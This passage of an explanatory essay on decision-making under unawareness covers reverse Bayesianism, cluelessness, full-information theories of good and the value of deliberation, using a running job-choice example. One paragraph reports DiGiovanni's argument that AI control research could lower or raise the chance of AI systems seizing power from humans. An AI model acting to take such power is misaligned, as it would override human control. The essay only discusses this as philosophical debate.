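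Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery never changes how a person ranks lotteries over outcomes she already knew, so the utilities of those outcomes stay fixed. A theory of framed contingencies that the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin published in 2010 also keeps utilities fixed, but lets a person's probabilities depend on how finely a description divides the states. In Dietrich's example of this dependence, someone may think that a war between two countries is likely, and then think it unlikely after considering that one of them would have to attack the other.

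The fall in Dana's evaluation from 58 to 50 fits both Dietrich's account and Karni and Vierø's. Dietrich can say that a broad outcome split and its parts received new utilities. Karni and Vierø can say that 58 was always the utility of the life she had pictured, and still is, but that a fifth of that outcome's probability has moved to a new outcome worth 18. The accounts differ over whether "taking the job" originally included her nephew's case. Dana probably couldn't say whether it did, since she had not thought about the case.

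Keeping the ratios fixed also doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, emphasise this gap and add an assumption to narrow it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that discovering an outcome can also rule out states that the person had thought possible.

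### Objections to keeping the ratios fixed

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had not thought of. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

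That example adds a new possibility, but dividing old ones can have the same effect. Suppose you think a foreign film at the local cinema is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that its language could be easy or difficult. You consider the cinema's owner simple-minded, so you put the chance of easy language at 80 per cent. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so you put the chance of a thriller at 70 per cent if the language is easy and 30 per cent if it is difficult. The chance of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent. The ratio between the probabilities of a thriller and a comedy has changed, although you have seen no new evidence about the film.

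Dana's nephew affects her probabilities in this way too. If he needed her, she might well move back and apply for approval again. Suppose she thinks his needing her would raise the chance of leaving within a year from 40 to 80 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance that he needs her, the overall chance of leaving is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 48 per cent, so staying is barely more likely than leaving. The same objection applies to Dietrich's R2. An overlooked effect that matters to someone will often affect what she would do next, so the ratios may well shift in the cases where awareness makes the most difference.

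A defender of the rule can reply that you were merely reasoning badly before, since you already knew what the cinema's owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have drawn the conclusion until you had thought of language as one way a film can be difficult. A defender can also reply that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no ratio between the probabilities of old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc, because to you the suspicion is the same as before.

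The most promising defence divides the change into two steps. Awareness grows first, with all the ratios intact, and ordinary learning follows. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) makes this precise by showing that beliefs measured after a discovery can reflect both steps, so the ratios may change even for someone who follows the rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) also separates two stages, in reply to similar counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He argues that we need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before we can say how probabilities should extend to the new list. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about her original probabilities may seem to break the rule, because the discovery can lead her to replace them with another set.

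Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step is often unexplained, because nothing happens in it that the person could learn from. The defence is stronger in the party case, where the friend's decision to mention it may itself be evidence. There is no such event in the cinema or in Dana's kitchen, and if a defender assumes one whenever the ratios change, nothing could ever violate the rule. Steele and Stefánsson still accept the rule where a new possibility has no bearing on how two old ones compare.

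### Expecting a surprise

The rule that a coherent person cannot predict which way she will revise her evaluations depends on averaging over the evaluations she might later make. To average over them, Dana has to list what she might come to think. At ten o'clock her list did not include her nephew, so she could not have allowed for the fall to 50 in any calculation.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies people who act on a mistaken picture of causes and then observe something it cannot explain. One example is the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras to collect it, and many of the snakes escaped. The model specifies what such a person will believe after seeing evidence she had thought impossible, though she may not foresee this herself. By her own probabilities, her evaluations are still correct on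 average, because she gives such evidence no probability. An outside observer might still see her lower them repeatedly. Experience will not always correct her mistake. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise, and every sunrise fits the tribe's belief that the ritual works.

People can, however, expect to discover something without knowing what. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), a person adds "none of the above" to her list of outcomes and gives it a probability and a utility. Someone choosing between two medicines, for instance, may allow for side effects that nobody can yet describe. If Dana had given a 10 per cent chance to something she hadn't thought of, and valued it at 28, she would have valued the job at 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 28 = 55 before she remembered her nephew. Modica's model allows for a similar doubt.

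A discovery can make what remains unknown seem smaller or larger. Mapping the Earth left less of it to discover, but finding the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. Karni and Vierø allow for both effects. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "none of the above" is well defined for the person using it, because she would need some grasp of all the possibilities to know what remains after removing the ones she can describe. They concede that she can have opinions about quite abstract propositions, but deny that rationality requires her to have an opinion about this one.

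A person can learn how often surprises occur. If 10 of the last 100 butterflies a collector caught belonged to species new to her, she can reasonably expect to find more new species, even if she can't imagine what they look like. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to this kind of sampling, so finding a new kind of object doesn't change the relative likelihoods of the familiar kinds.

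It is harder to learn how good or bad surprises tend to be. In Karni and Vierø's model, the utility of the unknown represents an attitude such as fear or excitement, which doesn't have to come from experience. Dana could instead use her record of past revisions to correct her next evaluation. The rule against foreseeable revisions then applies to her evaluation again, although she still can't say what will change it.

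But her record includes only the effects she eventually noticed. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that the possibilities that occur to people are a biased sample. Someone eager to act may think mostly of reasons in favour, and her reading and conversations also filter what she considers. Dana's overlooking her nephew might therefore mean that she has missed other bad effects too, or only that this one was unusually easy to miss. To tell which, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this effect under each hypothesis.

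### When a limited picture is good enough

Grant and Quiggin ask when the best choice in a person's limited picture would also be part of the best choice in the full one. Let u be the utility of everything she has considered and v the utility of everything she has not. They show that two conditions are enough:

- Her total utility has the form u + v + kuv, where k is a constant and both 1 + ku and 1 + kv are positive.
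- The events she has considered are statistically independent of those she has not.

If k is 0, the total is a sum, so any option that maximises the considered part also maximises the whole, and the second condition is unnecessary. Otherwise, 1 + k × total equals (1 + ku)(1 + kv), so the unconsidered part multiplies the figure for every option by the same positive factor and leaves their order unchanged.

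This works for money if a person's aversion to risk does not depend on how rich she is, in which case k is −1. Suppose two investments have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and she has forgotten about some savings with an expected utility of 0.2. With the savings included, the totals are 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, so the first investment is still better. Grant and Quiggin call a person's successive pictures sequentially consistent if each agrees with the full one in this way. She then still endorses her earlier decisions when she looks back with greater awareness, but without using information that arrived later.

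Dana doesn't meet the first condition, which requires that v not depend on the choices she has considered, because accepting the job would end her approval. The conditions cover matters that her choice wouldn't affect, such as forgotten savings, but not overlooked effects of the choice itself. Failing the first condition doesn't make her choice wrong, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If turning the job down is worth 45 once she has allowed for her nephew, she should still accept at 50.

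Grant and Quiggin add that limited awareness can be a greater problem for formal analysis than for rules of thumb. A formal analysis takes so much work that it usually covers few considerations, whereas a rule of thumb may roughly account for many.

DiGiovanni applies unawareness to the much larger question of how to choose what would be best for everyone, however distant in space or time. He proposes considering every reasonable way of making a vague possibility precise and calculating an expected value for each. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher in every case. If Dana knows only that the chance of her nephew needing her is between 10 and 30 per cent, the job's expected value is between 46 and 54. The job is still better than an alternative worth 45, but she cannot rank it against one worth 50.

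DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. The research might lower the chance that AI systems take power from humans and permanently impose their own values, or it might raise that chance by making AI companies complacent. He puts the change between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 1. He admits that he made these figures up, but argues that nobody has grounds for a much narrower range. To know that such work helps, we would have to know that the change it aims for would be good, and that the work would bring it about without side effects large enough to outweigh the benefit. Dana's nephew is an example of such a side effect. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone's good gives us no reason to prefer this work to doing nothing.

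The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, think that reasonable estimates of the benefit of reducing AI risk don't go nearly that low. He replies that they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire. They disagree largely about which estimates are reasonable, and his method can't settle that because it starts from a given set of reasonable estimates.

He accepts that people can usually be precise enough about local decisions. Dana can ask her sister's doctors how likely a long stay in hospital is, and ask the council how quickly it would approve her again. Many other decisions, such as whether to pass a law or found a school, are broader in scope than hers but narrower than the whole future. People can check only some of the important effects of those decisions in this way.

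## Whether longer thought settles on a final value

Dana's figure for the job has fallen from 70 to 64, 58 and then 50, and she may well think of something else tomorrow. Even with unlimited time, she might never reach a final figure. Whether she would depends on how much the effects she hasn't yet considered could matter, and on how she responds to them. Mathematicians have found conditions under which a valuation must settle, but a person thinking about her own life meets only some of them.

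### When later effects are too small to matter

The simplest way to guarantee an end is discounting, which means counting later benefits and harms for less. Suppose each year can be worth anything from −M to M to Dana, and she multiplies a year's value by d, a number below 1, for every year she has to wait for it. After the first n years, everything still to come can add or subtract at most

d^n × M + d^(n+1) × M + … = d^n × M / (1 − d).

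With d = 0.95 and M = 1, the whole future is worth at most 1 / 0.05 = 20, and everything after year 50 is worth at most 0.95^50 × 20, or about 1.54. Once she has worked out the first 50 years correctly, later years can change her total by at most 1.54 in either direction.

When she compares two options, the later years could raise one by up to 1.54 and lower the other by as much, so the gap between them could change by up to about 3.1. An option that leads by 4 after 50 years will therefore stay ahead. If it leads by only 0.5, she has to look 86 years ahead to be sure.

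Discounting limits only the revisions that come from looking further ahead. Dana's revisions came from considering her partner's work and her nephew's care, which concern the next few years. She could still change her mind about next spring repeatedly. Her total settles only if her estimate for each of the early years settles too.

People also disagree about whether she should discount. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that something will end the arrangement, it makes sense to use d = 0.95. Caring less about a pleasure merely because it comes later is harder to defend. In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called this ethically indefensible and blamed it on weakness of imagination.

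Without discounting, there is no such bound. If the effects are worth 1 and −1 in alternate years, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever. Even if the effects fade, the total may never settle, because they may fade too slowly. Effects of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to more than 7 after a thousand years and more than 14 after a million, and the total eventually passes any number.

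If good and bad effects alternate as they shrink, as in 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, the total settles at about 0.69. But if someone adds the same effects in a different order, taking two good ones for every bad one, the total settles at about 1.04. Both orders eventually include every effect, and the arithmetic is correct in each.

### Why a coherent learner's expectations converge

A theorem by the American mathematician Joseph Doob gives a more general guarantee that doesn't require discounting. It concerns martingales, which are sequences in which the expected next value always equals the present one. Suppose a person starts with coherent probabilities for everything she might learn, and her utilities lie between two fixed limits. If she keeps learning, forgets nothing, and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the theorem implies that, with probability 1, her expectation of how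 well an option will turn out converges to some number.

A simple trading example shows why. A contract pays £1 for every point of the job's eventual value, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Dana will buy or sell it at her current expectation of that value. A friend buys one from her when her expectation falls below 40 and sells it back when her expectation next rises above 60, so he makes at least £20 on every completed round. By her own probabilities each trade is fair, so his expected profit is zero. The most he can lose is £40, if he never gets to sell his last contract. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most 40 / 20 = 2, so the probability that her expectation swings between those levels forever is zero. The same reasoning works for any pair of levels.

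Coherence also limits how many large revisions she can expect. If she starts at 70, the squares of all her later revisions add up to at most 70 × 30 = 2,100 on average. Each revision of 12 points or more adds at least 144 to that sum, so she can expect fewer than 15 of them, even if she goes on learning forever.

Without limits on utility, a coherent person's valuation may never settle. For example, a valuation that rises or falls by 1 at each toss of a fair coin will keep changing forever. The theorem also doesn't imply that the final valuation is right. It is only the best estimate from everything the person ever learns, and someone who turns a job down may never learn much about it.

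Real people mainly fail the assumption that the learner starts with coherent probabilities for everything she could ever learn, and that all her later opinions follow from those probabilities and new facts. Dana went from 70 to 58 without learning any new facts. As Mennen objected in the discussion of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a theory with one fixed starting distribution has trouble handling such changes.

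A logical inductor's expectations converge without that assumption, but only eventually and only for bounded quantities it can already describe. Neither result covers an effect that was missing from Dana's list, such as her nephew's need for care. People also forget things, so their information doesn't always grow.

### A value that depends on the whole of an endless future

Even when utility is bounded, looking further ahead may never reveal what a history is worth. In an example from Demski's post, someone gets a utility of 10 if she ever pushes a button, no matter which day, and −10 if she never does. Waiting one more day doesn't lower her utility, but waiting forever lowers it by 20.

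Suppose we record each day without a push as 0 and the day of the push as 1. If a computer reading the record finds a 1, it can output the value, which is 10. If it has found only zeros, the value could still be either 10 or −10, however many it has read. Two histories can therefore match for any finite number of days and still differ in value by 20. With the discounting described above, two histories that match for 50 years can differ by at most about 3.1.

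No program can therefore calculate the utility of every such history from its daily record. But the agent can still have sensible expectations, as we would expect from Demski's conjecture about computable values for events. In his illustration, she starts with a probability of 1/4 that she will push on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pushing. Her expectations then change as follows.

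| Days without a push | Probability that she ever pushes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Her expectation approaches −10, although she can never be certain that she won't push the button. As Demski notes, an agent with these expectations would push it at once.

Kosoy thinks such utilities are strange and sees little reason to allow them. One of her objections is that there may be no best plan. Suppose waiting brings a small benefit, so that pushing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. Whatever day the agent chooses, the next day would be better, but an agent that always waits gets −10.

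Her point that the values of events can be uncomputable also comes from a variant of the example. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and pushes the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The first thousand days are easy to simulate, but the probability that the button ever gets pushed is a version of Chaitin's constant, a number that no program can calculate. She would prefer to understand agents with computable utilities thoroughly before generalising.

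Demski replied that he wants a theory broad enough to allow preferences that people might really have. Some common hopes do have this structure. For example, someone may want humanity never to die out, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that it never will. When there is no best plan, Demski would settle for limiting the agent's losses. He also concedes that if waiting brings some benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off the push forever while still believing that it would push one day. That belief would be coherent, and nothing would ever decisively refute it.

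### Moore and Lenman on distant effects

Dana cares mostly about herself and the people close to her, so many of the distant effects of her move don't matter to her. But a person who wants to do what is best for everyone cannot ignore them. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore saw that such a person needs a reason to think that distant effects won't reverse a judgement based on near ones. He suggested, rather hesitantly, that the effects of an act eventually become "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", which would be unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference close at hand. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart more confidently compared distant effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. Other philosophers have found it plausible that distant effects are large but the good and bad ones balance out.

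In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that an action's effects do not fade. He imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. His point didn't depend on Hitler, because anything that changes who has children, or when, changes who exists in the next generation, and these changes multiply with each generation after that.

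Lenman used this against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out his reasoning. The effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of all the effects. If rightness depends on all of them, we can hardly ever know whether an act was right, and this applies even to Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism must be false. The handout also suggests a reply. A reason we know about doesn't become weaker because there may be larger reasons we don't know about, just as a human life is worth no less when other lives are also at stake.

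### Which distant effects change the expected value

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts much of Lenman's picture of history but draws a different conclusion from it. In her example, someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them and slightly delays the people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child does is partly a result of the help, and most of it matters more than whether one person got across a road.

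These effects will not balance out either. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, many of them cancel, but the typical size of the total still grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects, the total is on average about 80 away from zero. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

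Expected value, by contrast, depends on what the person has reason to believe. Helping might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for each story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If the person gives both stories the same probability, the stories don't affect the difference in expected value between the two acts. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance "simple" cluelessness and considers it harmless for decisions.

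The two probabilities have to match almost exactly for the risks to cancel. Suppose helping is worth 1, a dictator would be worth −10^12, and helping and walking past each have a one in a billion chance of producing one. Each chance is then worth −1,000, and they cancel. If the chance were just 0.2 per cent higher with helping, that chance would be worth −1,002, and the person should walk past because the extra risk outweighs the benefit of helping.

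The argument therefore depends on a principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities when the evidence is the same on both sides. Lenman rejects this principle, as many philosophers do, because its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors' conclusions from medical trials also depend on some such assumption, and the stories about the old lady match each other so closely that it would be arbitrary to favour one.

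The cases she calls "complex" do change the expected value, or leave it unclear. In these cases, there are reasons to think one act would tend to have much better distant effects, different reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, directly and by affecting how many children families have later. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the children saved. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so no plausible principle of indifference makes them cancel.

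Greaves gives choosing which job to accept as an everyday example of the same structure. Dana's father, for instance, might make new friends if she moved away, or he might stop going out. She has some evidence for each possibility, and the two are not symmetrical. Further thought may give her more reasons on both sides without showing her how to weigh them. Like DiGiovanni, Greaves explores using a set of probabilities in such cases, and an option may be better under some of them and worse under others. But she points out that most people make everyday choices like this without much distress. She suggests that either donors to charity worry too much or her analysis has missed what troubles them.

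### Chance and what would have happened

Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman with a statistical argument. We may know almost nothing about the distant results of one act and still have good reason to believe that acts following a certain pattern tend to have better consequences. This reply helps more with a pattern that has a long record, such as keeping promises, than with an unusual act or with effects so distant that nobody has ever observed them.

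In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, the philosopher Derek Shiller revives Moore's suggestion in another form. He supposes that many events are genuinely matters of chance, so each act leaves open a vast number of possible futures. He measures an act's effect by how much it changes the probabilities of broad kinds of future, such as one with a genocide in the next century and one without. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a pack and then shuffles fairly, every card is as likely to come up as before. Similarly, the bandit's mercy may have raised the probability of Hitler's birth without making it more likely that someone just like him would come to power.

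Shiller's argument requires that the futures an act leaves open resemble a large random sample of those that were open before. That is plausible for helping someone across a road, but much less so for an act that pushes steadily in one direction, such as distributing millions of nets. The argument therefore supports Moore mainly in the cases where, according to Greaves, the expected value was already unaffected. Even there, it shows only that the shifts in probability are small, and the dictator example shows that a tiny shift can matter if the stakes are high enough.

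Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that comparing actual consequences faces a more fundamental problem than ignorance. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, so we must consider what would have happened if someone had performed it. Suppose you helped the old lady but could have gone to the pub. If you had gone and someone had tossed a coin after you arrived, it might have landed either way. Hájek holds that it is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The later history of the world depends on countless events of this kind.

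Hájek thinks determinism doesn't help much, because "you go to the pub" is too vague to fix what follows. Arriving 17 rather than 18 milliseconds after a given moment might change which people come to exist. Greaves assumes that a precise enough description of the act would determine the rest of history, but Hájek objects that this would require describing the whole world at that time. And even if God told you that arriving at the 17th millisecond would lead to a golden age, you couldn't arrive then on purpose. Hájek calls this problem "clumsiness", to distinguish it from cluelessness.

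Some philosophers believe there is a fact about which history would have followed any act, even if nobody could discover it. Hájek finds this hard to accept, because nothing in the actual world seems to make such facts true. He recommends comparing acts by expected value instead, using the chance of each result given the act. Those chances exist whether or not anyone performs the act. They also explain why it is wrong to connect a doomsday device to a coin toss, even though we can't say the device would destroy the world.

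If Hájek is right, there is no particular history that would have followed if Dana had taken a job she turned down, so her evaluations of that job cannot approach the utility of such a history. They can still approach an expected value, which is all the forecast view requires.

In 2026 the debate is mainly about how common complex cases are. DiGiovanni holds that our ignorance of possible effects makes nearly every attempt to do what is best for everyone a complex case. Some critics answer that unknown good and bad effects should cancel in expectation, as they do for the old lady. He replies that discovering one new effect should change what we think of the effects we haven't yet discovered, so we have no reason to expect an exact balance. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay from August 2026, objects that it is unclear when a person's understanding becomes too coarse for her to trust her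 best guess. DiGiovanni accepts some version of this problem but thinks our understanding of what is best for everyone is far too coarse. The essay was one of 76 entries in a competition on cluelessness. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said afterwards that their minds had not changed significantly.

### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want after finishing the kind of thinking that Dana has begun. Henry Sidgwick considered such a definition in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), on which a man's good is what he would now desire if the consequences of every course open to him were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination". He found the definition intelligible, but preferred one that referred to what it would be reasonable to desire.

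Richard Brandt developed the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear if he thought often enough about how few dogs bite. Brandt wanted the test to depend only on facts and logic, so that nobody would have to decide in advance what was worth wanting.

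In two papers of 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed person would want her actual self to want, instead of what she herself would want. He made this change because a fully informed person wouldn't want a map, but her less informed self might need one badly. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

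Lonnie's dehydration is a favourable case because he needs only one medical fact, and almost any informed version of him would give the same advice. Dana, though, is choosing between two ways of life. If her good is what she would want with full information, some condition must count as being fully informed and must lead to one set of wants. Several critics have denied that any condition does both.

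David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argued that a person can represent the same facts vividly in many ways, and that these may affect her desires differently. Dana can think of her father as living 200 miles away, as living four hours away by train, or as eating supper alone, and all three descriptions can be accurate. Brandt's test requires her to picture the facts vividly, but it doesn't determine which vivid picture she should use. If Brandt chose the picture that leads to the best desires, he would be relying on the idea of "good" that he set out to define.

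David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considered how anyone could come to know what very different lives are like. Reading about them may not be enough, so suppose the informed self has to live them. If she remembers each life as she goes on to the next, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Some lives also depend on ignorance of others, since a person who remembers life in a modern city cannot experience what it is like to grow up Amish and know nothing else. Suppose instead that she forgets each life before she begins the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel saw no reason to expect that suddenly remembering them all would leave her with a single, trustworthy point of view.

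Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People's characters affect what they can appreciate. A timid person may be unable to appreciate a bold life unless she becomes bolder, which may make it harder for her to appreciate a quiet one. Someone who could appreciate everything might have little in common with the person who wanted advice. Rosati asked why that person should accept the other's preferences as an account of her own good.

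A simple model shows how the order of learning can matter. Suppose Dana starts by rating the job at 50. Whenever she vividly imagines the work itself, her rating moves halfway towards 80. Whenever she imagines being far from her family, it moves halfway towards 40. If she imagines the work first, her rating goes to 65 and then to 52.5. If she imagines her family first, it goes to 45 and then to 62.5. If she keeps alternating, her rating never settles and ends up moving between about 67 and 53.

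This could not happen to the learner in Doob's theorem, because when she learns two facts by the standard rule, she ends up with the same probabilities whichever she learns first. If the order in which Dana imagines things makes a lasting difference, imagining them does more than give her information. Brandt's test is meant to change desires as well as beliefs, so his account is open to this objection, but the theorem is not.

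One reply from defenders is that Dana could correct for the order. If she keeps a running average of the ratings that each act of imagining suggests, each new one gets less weight, and her rating settles at 60 whichever side she starts with. But she then needs a reason to weight the two sides equally, and she can't get one from the facts about the job.

A defender can also limit the information to what is relevant to the choice. Dana can choose between this job and staying where she is without knowing what it is like to be Amish. This removes many of Sobel's hardest cases, but in the model, order can matter even with only two things to imagine.

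Railton's version also has an answer to Rosati, because the informed self gives advice for the actual person's situation and needn't want the same things for herself. People often take advice from doctors whose tastes they don't share. But a doctor advises on health, which is good for the patient whatever the doctor wants. On Railton's account, the adviser's wishes for the person determine what is good for her, so it matters much more who the adviser is.

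One can also accept that informed standpoints disagree and apply the definition only where they agree. Sobel himself later defended the broader view that a person's good depends on what she favours, in *From Valuing to Value* (2017). Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that when different ways of idealising a person lead to different results, she may have to decide for herself which to trust. Suppose the acceptable ways of informing Dana left her rating of the job anywhere between 53 and 67, but all left her rating of an alternative at 60. If the definition applies only where informed standpoints agree, there would be no fact about which was better for her, so she could not discover one by thinking longer.

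## Choosing before the evaluation has settled

The firm wants an answer from Dana whether or not her evaluation has settled. At ten o'clock on the first evening, before she remembers her nephew, she values accepting at 58. Suppose she gives staying where she is a value of 55. She can choose now or think for another hour first.

### What an hour's thought is worth

I. J. Good distinguished two standards for such a choice. Type I rationality, the usual ideal, ignores the effort of working out what to do. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as Russell and Subramanian quote him in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. To meet the second standard, Dana has to put a value on the hour. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined such a value while working on programs that play games. *Learning to select computations*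 (2017) explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the reasoner performs it and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all this computing. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

If an hour's thought is equally likely to move the value of accepting up or down by 10, Dana will end the hour at 68 or at 48. At 68 she accepts, and at 48 she stays put and gets 55. On average she gets

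0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 55 = 61.5.

Choosing now gives her 58, so the hour of thinking is worth 3.5 points. She should take it unless the lost sleep matters more to her than that. If the hour would move her figure by only 2, she would accept at either 60 or 56, so the thinking could not change her choice and would be worth nothing.

More generally, if one option leads by g and further thought is equally likely to raise or lower its estimated value by d, the thought is worth (d − g)/2 when d is larger than g, and nothing otherwise. Dana gains from the hour only because she can switch if her figure falls below the other option's, since she doesn't expect the hour to raise her figure on average.

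In 1967 Good proved that a coherent person always prefers to collect free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and reports that Frank Ramsey also had it in an unpublished note. Skyrms presents the proof as a comparison of two formulas. Someone who chooses now gets the highest of the options' average values, while someone who learns first gets the average of the highest values. The second can't be lower, because she could ignore what she learned. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) extends the argument to thinking by treating the result of a computation as one more piece of information.

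*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind the proof. One is that the person will respond sensibly to what she learns. The people who listed the results of gambles for two minutes gave rare prizes far too much weight, and someone who thinks like that can choose worse after learning more. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also fails for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such people should choose. That matters for the cases Greaves calls complex, where no single set of probabilities seems right.

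### Looking more than an hour ahead

The conclusion that a shift of 2 is worth nothing assumes that Dana will think for at most one hour. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) call this method "myopic" and point out that it tends to end deliberation too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one step.

Suppose each hour of thinking moves Dana's figure up or down by 2. If the first hour raises it to 60, she stops. If the first hour lowers it to 56, she thinks for a second hour, which may lower it to 54, and she will then prefer to stay put. She has a one-in-four chance of reaching 54, where staying put gains her 1 point, so the plan is worth 0.25 points. She expects to think for an hour and a half on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each hour loses her less than about 0.17 points, although the first hour alone would gain her nothing.

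Hay and colleagues also prove that Dana should expect to take no more steps of thinking than the value of perfect information divided by the value lost with each step. At ten o'clock her 58 is an average over sequels worth 90, 50 and 10, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If she could find out which was coming, she would accept only for the 90 and otherwise stay put, which is worth 55, so she could expect 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 55 = 65.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 7.5, and if each hour of thinking loses her half a point, she should expect to spend no more than 15 hours. This limit depends on her list of sequels, which did not yet include her nephew.

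The limit also applies only on average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and a reasoner can run simulated trials of the second for a small fee. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the evidence is as balanced as it was at the start. If a trial was worth the fee at the start, another is worth it now, because the fees already paid can't be recovered. The evidence is very unlikely to stay balanced for long, but there is no number of trials after which stopping is always right. A reasoner can therefore spend more on a decision than it was worth without making a mistake.

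Which option Dana should think about also depends on her alternatives. In an example from the same paper, with the figures rescaled here, a bold option is equally likely to be worth 35 or 65, and a steady one is equally likely to be worth 52.5 or 67.5. If her fallback is worth 40, she gains nothing by thinking about the steady option, because even its lower value beats the bold option's average of 50. Learning the value of the bold option is worth 2.5. If her fallback is worth 60, learning the bold option's value is still worth 2.5, but learning the steady option's value is worth 3.75.

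### How long to think about how long to think

Dana's 3.5 depends on a guess that an hour would change her figure by 10. She could spend ten minutes checking the guess, but then she would have to ask whether those ten minutes were worthwhile, and so on. Savage raised this difficulty in 1967, when he asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox.

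Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, starts from that question. In his example, a person chooses between $100 and an amount that is zero if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She knows this rule but not whether the number is prime. She could try to calculate the answer, but she may not know whether her calculator can handle a number that long. She could buy a book of algorithms, but she may not know whether the book is any good. Each way of reducing her uncertainty is a further option whose value is also uncertain.

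Lipman asks whether a decision-maker's list of options can ever be complete, so that it includes every way of resolving every doubt she has about anything on it. He proves that it can, provided there is some limit, which may be infinite, on how much a single computation reveals. Adding all the finite levels of options usually isn't enough, because some plans use a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, and so belong to none of the finite levels. Lipman therefore continues past them, using infinite ordinal numbers, and shows that eventually adding levels produces no new options.

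The economist, rather than the person choosing, works through these levels in order to describe how that person sees her situation. Lipman argues that once the description is complete, the only sensible assumption is that she picks whatever seems best to her.

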